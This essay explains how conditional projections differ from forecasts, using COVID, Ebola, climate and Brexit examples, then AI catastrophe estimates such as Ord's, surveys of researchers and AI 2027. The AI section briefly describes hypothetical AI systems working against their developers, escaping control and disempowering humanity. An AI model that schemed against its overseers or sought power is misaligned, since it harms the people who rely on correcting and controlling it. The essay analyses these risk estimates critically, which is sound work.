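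A motive doesn't prove dishonesty, and some people correct mistakes that would have helped their own side, as AIER and National Review did over Ferguson's supposed retraction.

Modellers have interests too, since a large figure brings them attention and the condition protects them if the harm turns out to be small. In *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, Briggs (2014) objects that scientists can't rescue a bad forecast by claiming it was only a projection. This is a good objection to anyone who adds the condition after the event, but a much weaker one to modellers who stated it from the start, as Ferguson's and Hansen's teams did.

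People on all sides can also remember the condition when it helps their case. In February 2026, two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, attacked the Covid Inquiry's figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They pointed out that the Inquiry had criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts and had then presented a scenario as historical fact. "Scenario models are 'what ifs'," they wrote. They were right, and the figure of 510,000 deaths, which many opponents of lockdowns still count as a failed forecast, also came from a scenario model.

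## Telling a misread projection from a wrong one

A critic who ignores a projection's condition has misread the projection, which may still be wrong. Telling the two errors apart requires checking whether the condition was published beforehand, whether it held, how large the response was, and how much harm would have followed without that response.

| Projection | Condition and where it appeared | Did it hold? | Response | Likely outcome without the response | Verdict |
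|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 9: 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain | No control measures or changes in behaviour; in the results section but not the summary | No | Very large: lockdowns, voluntary caution, later vaccines | Several hundred thousand deaths, perhaps well under 510,000 | Misread and untested, possibly too high |
| CDC: 550,000 reported Ebola cases | No further interventions or changes in behaviour; in the paper | No | Large: safer care and burials, treatment beds | Many more cases than occurred, but probably fewer than 550,000 | Misread and untested, probably too high |
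| Hansen's Scenarios A and B: 0.33 and 0.28°C of warming per decade | Growing emissions, including CFCs; in the paper | No | Large for CFCs, small for other gases | Somewhat faster warming than occurred | Misread and somewhat wrong |
| IPCC 1990: 0.3°C of warming per decade | Few limits on greenhouse gases; in the summary for policymakers | No | Large for CFCs, small for other gases | Somewhat faster warming than occurred | Misread; sound physics but too much forcing |
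| RCP8.5: 4.3°C of warming by late this century | No climate policy, fast population growth, much more coal; in the 2011 paper | No | Moderate: climate policy and support for clean energy | About 3.5°C | Misread, and too high for a typical world without climate policy |

All five conditions were published before the arguments began, and none of them held, so it is a mistake to judge any of these figures as a forecast. But the response doesn't clearly explain the whole gap between projection and outcome in any of the five cases.

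For some of these projections, we can roughly estimate how much of the gap between projection and outcome arose because conditions differed from those assumed. In the CDC's own analysis of Liberia up to the end of October 2014, the response accounts for about 55% of the gap. Correcting the forcing removes about 60% of the excess warming in Hansen's Scenario B, mostly because of CFCs. For RCP8.5, the world's progress explains at most 0.7°C of a 1.7°C gap, or about 40%.

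The response to the epidemic explains some or all of the gap between Report 9's projection and the actual deaths, depending on how much people differ in their risk of infection. If they differ as much as Wood and colleagues think, an unchecked epidemic would have killed about 325,000 to 350,000 people, and the response explains between 40% and 60% of the gap, depending on how one counts the actual deaths. If Report 9's figure was right, the response explains the whole gap.

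These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The Ebola percentage is probably too low because it leaves out any caution before late September, and the RCP8.5 percentage is probably too high because solar panels would have become somewhat cheaper anyway.

### An excuse for every failed warning

An astrologer tells a king that a flood will destroy the city unless he builds a temple. The king builds it and no flood comes, so the astrologer takes the credit. If a flood had come, the astrologer could have said the temple was too small.

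Critics of no-intervention projections object that "people responded" works in the same way, since people nearly always do something about a well-publicised danger.

The excuse is indeed nearly always available, but it isn't always equally good. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, it has an 80% chance of causing harm when nobody responds, a 60% chance after a weak response and a 10% chance after a strong one. If it is imaginary, there will be no harm whatever people do. When no harm occurs, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the danger was real:

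P(real | no harm) = 0.5 × P(no harm | real) / (0.5 × P(no harm | real) + 0.5)

With no response, the quiet outcome lowers the person's probability that the warning was right from 50% to about 17% (0.1/0.6), so it counts heavily against the warning. The probability falls to 29% after a weak response and only to 47% after a strong one.

Modellers who say that a response to their warning prevented the harm need to show that the response was strong and came early enough to make the difference. The astrologer can't do this, because there is no reason to think that temples stop floods. Even a strong response doesn't vindicate the warning, since the absence of harm never raises the chance that the danger was real above 50%. Evidence for the danger has to come from somewhere else.

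### Where the other evidence comes from

Writing down a projection's conditions in detail beforehand makes it harder to invent excuses later. Hansen's team listed the growth it assumed for each gas, so anyone can compare those figures with measurements. A modeller who had specified only "business as usual" could decide afterwards what level of emissions that meant.

Figures for other policies are even more useful, because one of those policies is often fairly close to what people actually do. Ferguson's team can't blame the errors in Report 9's four-measure scenario on the response, because that scenario already included a response. The same is true of the CDC's scenario of a prompt expansion of treatment units in Liberia.

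Researchers can check some inputs, such as how deadly a virus is, no matter how people respond to the projection. An input can already look doubtful when the projection is published, as RCP8.5's assumption about solar panel prices did.

There may also be places or periods with little response, or at least no lockdown, such as Sweden in 2020 and England during the omicron wave. Neither was completely free of intervention, but a large overestimate in either is harder to attribute to the response. Comparing the projection with early results also helps, though a model that is right for two weeks can still be badly wrong after five months.

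### How the Scenario Modeling Hub scores its projections

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has a systematic way of testing conditional projections. In December 2020, it brought together independent modelling teams to project what would happen under agreed assumptions. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) describes 16 rounds of projections made between February 2021 and November 2022. The Hub published 14 of them, leaving out a practice round and a round that the omicron variant made obsolete before its release.

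Each round had four scenarios, usually combining two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less contagious variant. Between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks, and the Hub combined their results.

The first step is to check the assumptions. If two scenarios assume that 70% and 80% of people will get vaccinated, the true figure should fall between them. Howerton and colleagues had enough data to check 19 of these pairs of assumptions, and the true value fell within the range for 14.

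The second step is to find the projections whose assumptions came close to what happened. Once a variant the scenarios had not anticipated made up half of infections nationally, the researchers excluded the remaining weeks of that round, which removed 79 of 400 projected weeks. For the other weeks, they kept the scenario closest to the real vaccination rates and variants, or two if they could not choose between them. This left 31% of all scenario-weeks, where a scenario-week is one week of one scenario.

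Only then did they compare the projections with the outcomes. One measure was how often the outcome fell within the 95% prediction interval, which should happen 95% of the time. Another was a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. For a single interval from l to u, it is:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 points to the score. Suppose a team gives an interval of 100 to 200 deaths. If 150 people die, the score is 100. If 210 die, it is 100 + 40 × 10 = 500. Lower scores are better, so a team can't do well by giving very wide intervals or very narrow ones that often miss. The researchers combined the scores for 11 intervals with the error of the median.

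A score means little without something to compare it with, so they used two benchmarks. The naive benchmark assumes the numbers will stay the same. The other is a set of forecasts made four weeks ahead by a separate group of teams. In the last two rows of the table, a value below 1 means the Hub did better than the benchmark.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within the 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
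| Score relative to the naive benchmark | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The Hub was overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome only about 80% of the time, and a typical single model's did so only about 40% of the time. The combined projections clearly beat the naive benchmark but did worse than the four-week forecasts, which isn't surprising because the forecasters usually had much more recent data.

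New variants were the most common reason projections stopped applying. They invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. Data from later weeks can't test those projections, which didn't cover the new variants.

A more serious failure came in 2021, when the Hub missed the timing and size of the delta wave in two rounds, even though its scenarios covered the right range for how contagious delta was. These projections were wrong by the evaluation's standards. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and people relaxing during a lull in cases. A later round on fading immunity also did badly, although its main assumption agreed with later research. Across all rounds, the Hub's median projection showed an increase in only 24% of the periods when the numbers were rising, which is when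 hospitals most need a warning.

If the models work well, the scenarios closest to reality should also give the best projections. This was true in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, the Hub's projections were sometimes accurate even though the scenario's assumptions were wrong.

The evaluation's biggest limitation is that the researchers found no good data on how well people complied with restrictions. They could count vaccinations, but they could not tell which scenarios for compliance had come true. The method is therefore weakest on the point that causes most arguments about Report 9. Howerton and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the best scenario afterwards gives the Hub an advantage over the forecasters.

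The method can't show whether a strict no-intervention projection was right or wrong. Applying it to Report 9 would mean setting aside the projected 510,000 deaths, because Britain never came close to doing nothing, and testing the suppression scenarios instead.

### The recession forecast for a vote to leave the EU

HM Treasury's *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU* (2016) is a harder case. Published a month before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, it projected the effects of a vote to leave over the next two years. In the milder of its two scenarios, the economy shrinks by 0.1% in each of the four quarters from July 2016. After two years, it is 3.6% smaller than it would have been after a vote to remain, and 520,000 more people are unemployed. In the severe scenario, the economy is 6% smaller and 820,000 more people are unemployed.

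Britain voted to leave, but no recession followed. The economy grew by 0.6% in the first full quarter after the vote, and Euronews (2017) reported that Brexit supporters saw this as proof of scaremongering.

The main condition, a vote to leave, had held, but defenders of the Treasury pointed to two other assumptions that had not. David Smith of The Times argued that the Treasury had not realised that the Bank of England might act, or that the government might wait before triggering Article 50, the treaty clause that starts a two-year period for negotiating withdrawal. A columnist in City AM's *2016* called this "dire sophistry", because monetary policy takes time to work and consumers and investors look ahead.

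Both assumptions appear in the document. The Treasury cited the prime minister's statement that voters would expect the Article 50 process to start straight away. The government did not give notice until 29 March 2017, nine months after the vote, as the pro-EU campaign group London4Europe points out in *Short and long term forecasts*. The Treasury also assumed that the Bank would leave its interest rate unchanged and that the government's budget would provide only automatic help, such as higher spending on unemployment benefits.

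The Treasury said it was modelling scenarios rather than forecasting. But the chancellor, George Osborne, wrote in the foreword that the shock of a vote to leave "would push our economy into a recession" and that the document "provides the facts". Voters had good reason to take the document as a prediction of what would happen if they chose to leave.

The Bank of England did respond. On 4 August it announced a cut in its interest rate to 0.25%, £60 billion of government bond purchases, up to £10 billion of corporate bond purchases and a scheme to provide banks with cheap funding, according to its *Inflation Report Press Conference* (2016). Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, was judging his own policy when he later said that 250,000 jobs could have been lost if the Bank had done nothing (Business Insider, *CARNEY*). His figure is about half of the Treasury's 520,000.

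The Bank's forecast from the same day is better evidence. Carney said the Bank expected little growth over the next few quarters and a rise in unemployment from 4.9% to around 5.5%, even after the stimulus. Saunders, a member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, said in the 2017 speech *Ten months after the EU Referendum* that the Bank had forecast quarterly growth close to zero until early 2017.

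The Treasury projected that the economy would shrink by 0.1% a quarter without stimulus, the Bank expected roughly zero growth with it, and the economy grew by 0.6%. On these numbers, the stimulus explains about 0.1 percentage points of the Treasury's 0.7-point error. This estimate is rough, because the two institutions made their projections separately, and Saunders allows that looser policy may have helped more than expected. But Saunders also says that monetary policy usually takes one to three years to have its full effect, and the Treasury projected that the recession would begin a month before the Bank acted.

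A defender could reply that an extra 0.1 points a quarter would have turned four small falls into no change. This would justify the word "recession", but it wouldn't explain most of the error in the growth figures.

The delay to Article 50 is little better as an excuse. The Bank made its gloomy August forecast six weeks after the vote, before the government had given notice. The Treasury had also written that the uncertainty would follow from the referendum result itself. The delay may have calmed some businesses, but it didn't remove the cause of the recession that the Treasury described.

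The Treasury's inputs explain more. It assumed that uncertainty would rise sharply and stay high for two years. According to Saunders, the Bank's measure of uncertainty jumped after the vote but was roughly back to normal by April 2017. The Treasury also assumed that household borrowing rates would rise by 0.7 percentage points. Instead, the average rate on a common type of two-year fixed mortgage fell by more than half a point, partly because of the Bank's measures. Stronger growth in the rest of the world, which had nothing to do with the referendum, also helped.

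Consumer spending was another surprise. NIESR's *Brexit forecasters* (2017), a review by an economic research institute, found that consumption grew by 2.8% in 2016, the fastest since 2007. When inflation then rose, households kept spending by saving less. NIESR also found that its own forecast and the OECD's had been relatively accurate, while the Treasury's was too pessimistic. NIESR was assessing its own forecast, but the comparison is still useful because the Treasury had used NIESR's economic model. This suggests that the shocks the Treasury fed into the model were a bigger problem than the model itself.

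The Treasury's claim about a recession was therefore mostly wrong, and the response explains only a small part of the error. Its projection that the pound would fall by 12% was much more accurate, since the actual fall was about 10%.

The 3.6% loss is harder to judge, because it compares Britain after the vote with a Britain that had voted to remain. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank, reviewed the analysis for the Treasury and called its estimates reasonable. Three years later, Bean (2019) wrote in *Brexit* that the immediate recession in the forecast had not happened, but that growth had been about two percentage points weaker than elsewhere. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimate that the loss built up steadily to between 6% and 8% of GDP by the end of 2025. The economist Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic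 Impact of Brexit’*, calls that paper "almost entirely wrong", though he accepts that Brexit may have done some harm.

Large losses by 2025 would not make the claim about 2016 correct. Andy Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, said the miss in the Bank's own forecasts was "more a question of timing" than a reason to rethink the outlook, as The Independent reported. Forecasters can always use that excuse unless they have given a date. The Treasury had given one, and had already published a separate analysis of the long-term effects.

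## What AI catastrophe estimates assume about the response

HM Treasury gave dates and listed its assumptions before the 2016 referendum, so people could later check which assumptions had held. Published estimates of AI catastrophe often include neither dates nor assumptions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers, reports that experts' estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty and depend heavily on how the experts assume institutions will respond.

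Most of these estimates concern superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. The fear is that people will build it, lose control of it, and then die out or permanently lose their say over the future. Some experts account for what people will do to prevent this. Others leave out part of that response, and many don't say whether they included it.

### Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, permanent collapse or permanent dystopia.

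Ord wrote that these estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". They would have been "substantially higher" if they had assumed business as usual, with concern and spending staying where they were, but Ord thought that such figures would overstate the real danger. Ord put the total existential risk at 1 in 6, and suggested that humanity had been heading for 1 in 3 but would probably act in time to halve that risk. The book gives no business-as-usual figure for AI alone, so there is no basis for doubling the 1 in 10 estimate for AI.

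The same estimate can still produce a figure of 1 in 5. Ord started from about a one in two chance that someone will build AI that outperforms humans at almost every task within the century. If only AI of that kind could cause the catastrophe, the risk once it exists is:

0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

This is still not a business-as-usual figure, because both numbers allow for a response.

Ord's estimate already counts much of the benefit of a good response, but people who see it outside the book may not learn this. The University of Oxford's alumni article *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE* quotes him putting the chance that humanity doesn't get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the quotation doesn't mention the response. A reader could easily take this for the risk if nobody acts, and conclude that a good response would bring it well below 1 in 6.

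Ord's margin of error is larger than the effect of the condition. He says each figure in the book "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", so the AI estimate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out, it is also unclear whether "unaligned" covers people who deliberately misuse AI.

### Estimates that leave out some of the response

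In August 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student working on AI safety at Berkeley. Asya Bergal asked how likely it was that "by default things go well", without extra safety research "or something like that". Shah answered 80 to 90% and settled on 90%, though he said this felt far too confident.

The summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* is more exact. It gives a 90% chance that AI will not cause human extinction by working against people, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists". Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, were doing much of the research on catastrophic AI risk at the time.

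The remaining 10% is far from a strict no-intervention projection, because the condition removes only the longtermists. Shah was optimistic mainly because AI would probably improve gradually, so ordinary AI researchers would notice problems and fix them. As an example, Shah cited the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems were treating some people unfairly. Shah guessed about a 70% chance of doom if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, leaving no time for corrections. Much of the difference between 10% and 70% comes from the response Shah expected from other people.

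The condition changed within three months. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reported a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". This wording could mean that nobody does anything more, and it covers every kind of harm, not only extinction. In the comments on Bergal's post, a reader pointed out that the same 90% had appeared with three different wordings. Shah replied that the one about longtermists was the best, and that the answer might have been 80% or 95% at another time of day.

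*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports the answers to a more careful question, which was sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk and answered by 44. It asked how likely the future is to turn out far worse than necessary because of humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research". The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. When the cause was instead AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

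It is tempting to read the 20% as the risk if humanity does too little safety research. It is actually the chance that humanity does too little *and* that this ruins the future. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of too little research, and an 80% risk in that case, would answer:

0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

The word "enough" also confused some respondents, although Bensinger had explained it. The comparison was with a world that makes a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced AI arrives. One respondent admitted to picturing something merely "much better" than today's research. Another asked which two worlds the second question was comparing.

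A recent estimate comes much closer to a no-intervention projection. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The report dates from September 2026, so if humanity survives to late 2029 without either, that will count heavily against the estimate. If governments do intervene, the estimate will be untested. However, "regulation" is vague, since some AI laws already exist. Unless Williams explains how much regulation would count, a defender could claim in 2029 that the condition never held.

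### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a conditional prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare quotes the full version, which is that if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

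Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding. That condition can hold even if people respond to the danger. Companies could, for example, spend billions on safety research without changing their methods or understanding much. The response Yudkowsky and Soares want is for nobody to build superintelligence. A reader who expects governments to prevent it from being built can therefore accept their claim and still think extinction unlikely.

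Other statements of Yudkowsky's view come without the condition. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), an article in The New York Times, opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was "a 99.5 percent chance that A.I. was going to kill me". If the 99.5% applies only once someone has built superintelligence, a person who also sees a one in five chance that the world stops would forecast about 80%:

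0.995 × 0.8 ≈ 0.80

If the 99.5% estimate is a forecast, the remaining 0.5% covers every way of surviving, including a successful ban. That would be a very bleak view for someone campaigning for a ban, but they could hold it without contradicting themselves.

### Surveys and interviews that leave it open

The main question on extinction in the largest survey of AI researchers does not specify how people will respond to the risk. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2023 with 2,778 participants and published it in 2024. One version of the question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered. Taken literally, the question asks for a forecast, which should allow for everything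 people will do, but nobody knows how many respondents read it that way.

Another survey question was conditional on someone developing AI that can outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction in that case. The share was as high as 51% on other questions.

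The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis". AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a different objection, that unconcerned people quit the survey partway through. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and the medians would stay at 5% even if all the dropouts were the least worried. This is a good defence of the sample, but it doesn't show that respondents thought hard about the question, let alone about how people would respond to the risk.

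Researchers reused the AI Impacts question at a public event at Harvard, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median in the original survey. The extra word may have contributed, since it suggests that nothing holds AI back. But people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. They also chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023. To measure the word's effect, researchers would have to show it to only a random half of the audience.

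Better evidence comes from an August 2020 survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10%, but it was 25% if longtermists and like-minded people did no further work on the problem. The median more than doubled even though this condition removed only one group's work. The means were closer together, at 23% and 32%.

Figures from interviews are the hardest to interpret. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10–25%. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gave a 20% probability that it "turns out catastrophic". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but, as Klainerman notes, gave no time horizon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)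 also attributes a 50% figure to Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, citing Wikipedia's list of such figures. None of these brief statements specifies what people do about the danger. Ranking the figures means comparing different events under different conditions.

### One set of beliefs, five numbers

Suppose a researcher sees three ways the years to 2050 could go. There is a 30% chance that governments halt the development of superintelligence, in which case there is no catastrophe. There is a 40% chance that developers build it after a large safety effort, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. And there is a 30% chance that they build it with no safety measures beyond those of 2026, with an 80% risk. The forecast is:

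0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.32

The researcher could truthfully give any of the following figures in an interview.

| Question | Answer | Similar published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe by 2050, all things considered? | 32% | Ord |
| How likely is it if someone builds superintelligence? | 46% | AI Impacts' question about AI that outperforms humans at every task |
| How likely is it if they build it with no new safety measures? | 80% | Yudkowsky and Soares |
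| How likely is it if they build it after a large safety effort? | 20% | – |
| How likely is a catastrophe that a large safety effort would have prevented? | 18% | Bensinger's first question |

The second answer is 0.32 divided by the 0.7 chance that someone builds superintelligence. The last answer is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2), because a large effort would have cut the risk from 80% to 20% in the scenario without one.

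If one newspaper printed the 80% and another printed the 18%, the figures would seem to come from an alarmist and a moderate. If governments then halted development and no catastrophe happened by 2050, people could fairly score only the 32% as a prediction of whether one would happen, because the 80% would be untested.

Two people can also give the same number for opposite reasons. Suppose a second researcher is sure that someone will build superintelligence and thinks the risk is 32% whatever precautions people take. Both researchers then have the same p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability of such a catastrophe. A survey would record them as agreeing, even though only the first has any reason to fund safety research.

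### Why people misread them

The phrase "by default" causes much of the confusion. "By default, AI kills everyone" could mean that this will happen if nobody changes course, just as a default setting on a computer applies until somebody changes it. It could also mean that this is the most likely outcome. "Business as usual" had two meanings in the same way in the argument over RCP8.5. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says that losing control is "the default outcome of building superhuman AI". This wording includes the condition that somebody builds it, but doesn't specify how easily anyone could change the default.

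Many estimates have no end date, so a year without a catastrophe can't prove them wrong. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that "p(doom)" can refer to AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200 years. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for any point in the indefinite future, according to a footnote to King's post. In the August 2020 survey, the median was 10% with no time limit and 5% for the next 50 years, so leaving out the date can double the figure.

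People who give a p(doom) usually don't give a second estimate for a world that responds well. By contrast, the CDC's Ebola paper included a scenario in which the epidemic ended, which a careful journalist could find. Someone who hears that an expert's p(doom) is 50% can't tell whether a strong response would bring it down to 5% or to 45%.

For AI, the response is also well under way, and some of the people giving estimates are part of it. Shah's 2019 estimate assumed no further work by people like Shah, a condition that no longer holds. Shah now works on safety at Google DeepMind and, in the 2026 interview *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, describes planning for problems that could arise within about three months to five years. The baseline for "without additional intervention" changes each year, so the phrase needs a date, just as "current policies" does in an energy scenario.

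If AI turns out to be less dangerous than people feared, it will be hard to say why. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord distinguishes risks that people have reduced from risks that turn out to have been smaller all along. Cutting emissions reduced the danger from climate change, while learning that a given amount of carbon dioxide is less likely to cause extreme warming only changed what scientists knew. Ord doesn't sort the changes in AI this way, but the distinction is useful there too. The leading AI systems used to be game-playing agents that knew nothing of human values. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and are not inherently agents, so Ord thinks the classic story of an AI seizing power doesn't directly apply to them. If the shift to language models keeps people safe, the earlier estimates were too high even for a world without a response, because companies didn't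 make that shift in response to warnings. If years of testing and repairs keep people safe, the estimates could have been right for that world.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, combines dated forecasts with a conditional story. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its AI research. By March 2027 it has a system that can do the work of the best programmers, faster and more cheaply. Later that year its staff find evidence that their most advanced system is working against them.

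From there the story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and within a few years AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, replaces the system with ones that are easier to monitor, and humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power. The story is therefore clearer than most about what the catastrophe depends on, but a reader who knows only the first ending could mistake it for a forecast of what will happen.

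Readers can check the dated forecasts of AI abilities in "AI 2027" whichever of its endings they find more convincing. "AI 2027" forecast that AI agents would solve 85% of the problems in a standard programming test by mid-2025. The best models scored about 75% that summer, so progress was somewhat slower than forecast. The forecast for March 2027 can be checked soon. The forecasts still depend partly on how people respond, since a government that restricted AI because of the warning would also delay its progress. But that wouldn't explain a missed benchmark forecast for mid-2025, a few months after publication.

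The title makes the timeline look more certain than it was. The authors' single most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, but their median estimates were already later when they published. By late 2025 they had moved those medians later still, and Kokotajlo was talking of around 2030. People who repeat the date usually leave out these details. For example, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives 2027 in a table of predicted dates and cites the scenario for it.

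A slower timeline is evidence against the forecasts of AI's abilities, but it is little evidence about whether a reckless race would end in extinction. It may even make the better ending more likely by giving people longer to respond. Similarly, if AI programmers arrive exactly on schedule in March 2027, that will not show that the predictions about what happens next are right.

### The sceptics' objection

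Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their theory from evidence. A theory with "no testable predictions about earlier systems" is, they write, "functionally unfalsifiable", though they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee that AI with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly, and then claimed that their theory had always allowed for this. Barnett and colleagues have an obvious interest in the answer, since they work at an AI company and open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, but their objection still deserves a response.

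A forecast of AI catastrophe is harder to test when it doesn't state what response it assumes. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who never mentioned the response can say that people responded, and one who gave no end date can say that it hasn't happened yet. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to record that the forecast was right, so people can only see forecasts of extinction fail or remain open.

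Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered a related objection in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might not be safe, and later gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm and trusts the doctor less each time, then takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that a warning that something bad might happen this time is not a failed prediction if nothing bad happens.

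This is a good reply to people who mock every early warning about AI. But the patient ignored the doctor each time, so nobody can excuse the earlier warnings by saying that they worked. They were fair tests, and how much trust the doctor should lose depends on the probability attached to each. Suppose the patient starts out undecided between the doctor, who gives a 2% chance of death at each dose, and a friend who thinks the drug is harmless. After three safe doses, the chance that the doctor is right has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%:

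0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1) ≈ 0.485

If the doctor had said 90% each time, it would have fallen to about 0.1%. Alexander makes the same point about people who repeatedly predict a dictatorship, arguing that those who give high probabilities should lose trust quickly. But the doctor has to state the number before the patient takes the drug. Someone who has only warned that AI "could" be catastrophic can decide afterwards whether that meant 2% or 90%.

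The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) unfairly lists the year 2000 problem among predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong, even though programmers had spent years fixing the software. It also recalls Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", which is a fair example of a failed warning because that date has passed. The reviewer correctly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

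Barnett and colleagues also rely on a response, since they expect developers to release AI systems, notice what goes wrong and fix it, as OpenAI did between its first language model and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough to win a conflict with humanity, because nobody will get a second try. So the two sides disagree largely about how well the response will work. If AI causes no catastrophe after twenty years of repairs, sceptics could be right that the danger was manageable and worriers could still be right that it was real.

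### Stating an estimate that people can check

In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025), Yudkowsky complains that a bare p(doom) hides what matters. "You want action-conditional doom", he writes, meaning the risk given what people do, and he suggests asking for the least demanding policy that would prevent extinction. Commenters on the post reasonably pointed out that it isn't clear who would carry out the policy, or whether "prevent" means cutting the risk to 10% or to zero.

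The post itself recommends separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions" from the risk all things considered. One commenter predicted what would happen next: somebody would quote the first figure, and somebody else would take it for what will happen on the current path. That seems very likely, given what happened to Imperial's 510,000 deaths. The best protection is to publish both figures in the same sentence, so that it takes some effort to quote one without the other. The researcher with five numbers could write:

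"The risk of catastrophe from AI by 2050 is 80% if developers build superintelligence with only the safety measures of 2026, 20% if they first make a large safety effort, and 32% allowing for what people will probably do."

The "large safety effort" would need a definition that strangers could check. An author might specify a treaty with inspections of large data centres, or a rule that companies must pass an outside safety test before each release. "If humanity responds well" isn't enough, because experts disagree about what that would involve. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts when people should build human-level AI or better, with options ranging from never to as fast as possible. Respondents at opposite ends would be unlikely to agree on what counts as a good response.

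An estimate for 2050 also needs a prediction that people can check much sooner. An author who expects AI to turn on its developers could give a probability that the safety fixes for one generation of models will fail on the next by a stated date. That would be the kind of testable prediction Barnett and colleagues asked for, and the author should lower the estimate if the fixes keep working. Developers will repair whatever faults they find, so it would help to measure models before the repairs as well as after. Measurements taken only afterward could miss the evidence that the repairs were needed.

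Giving more figures can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The post on Yudkowsky's thread advises most people to give a range instead of a single number, and Shah's answer of 80 to 90% fits that advice. The AI researcher Neel Nanda declined when an interviewer asked for a p(doom), explaining that such off-the-cuff numbers seem to matter "more than they do". Declining is better than giving a number without its condition. But someone who wants governments to act on an estimate should give them the condition, the date and the figure for a world in which people respond.
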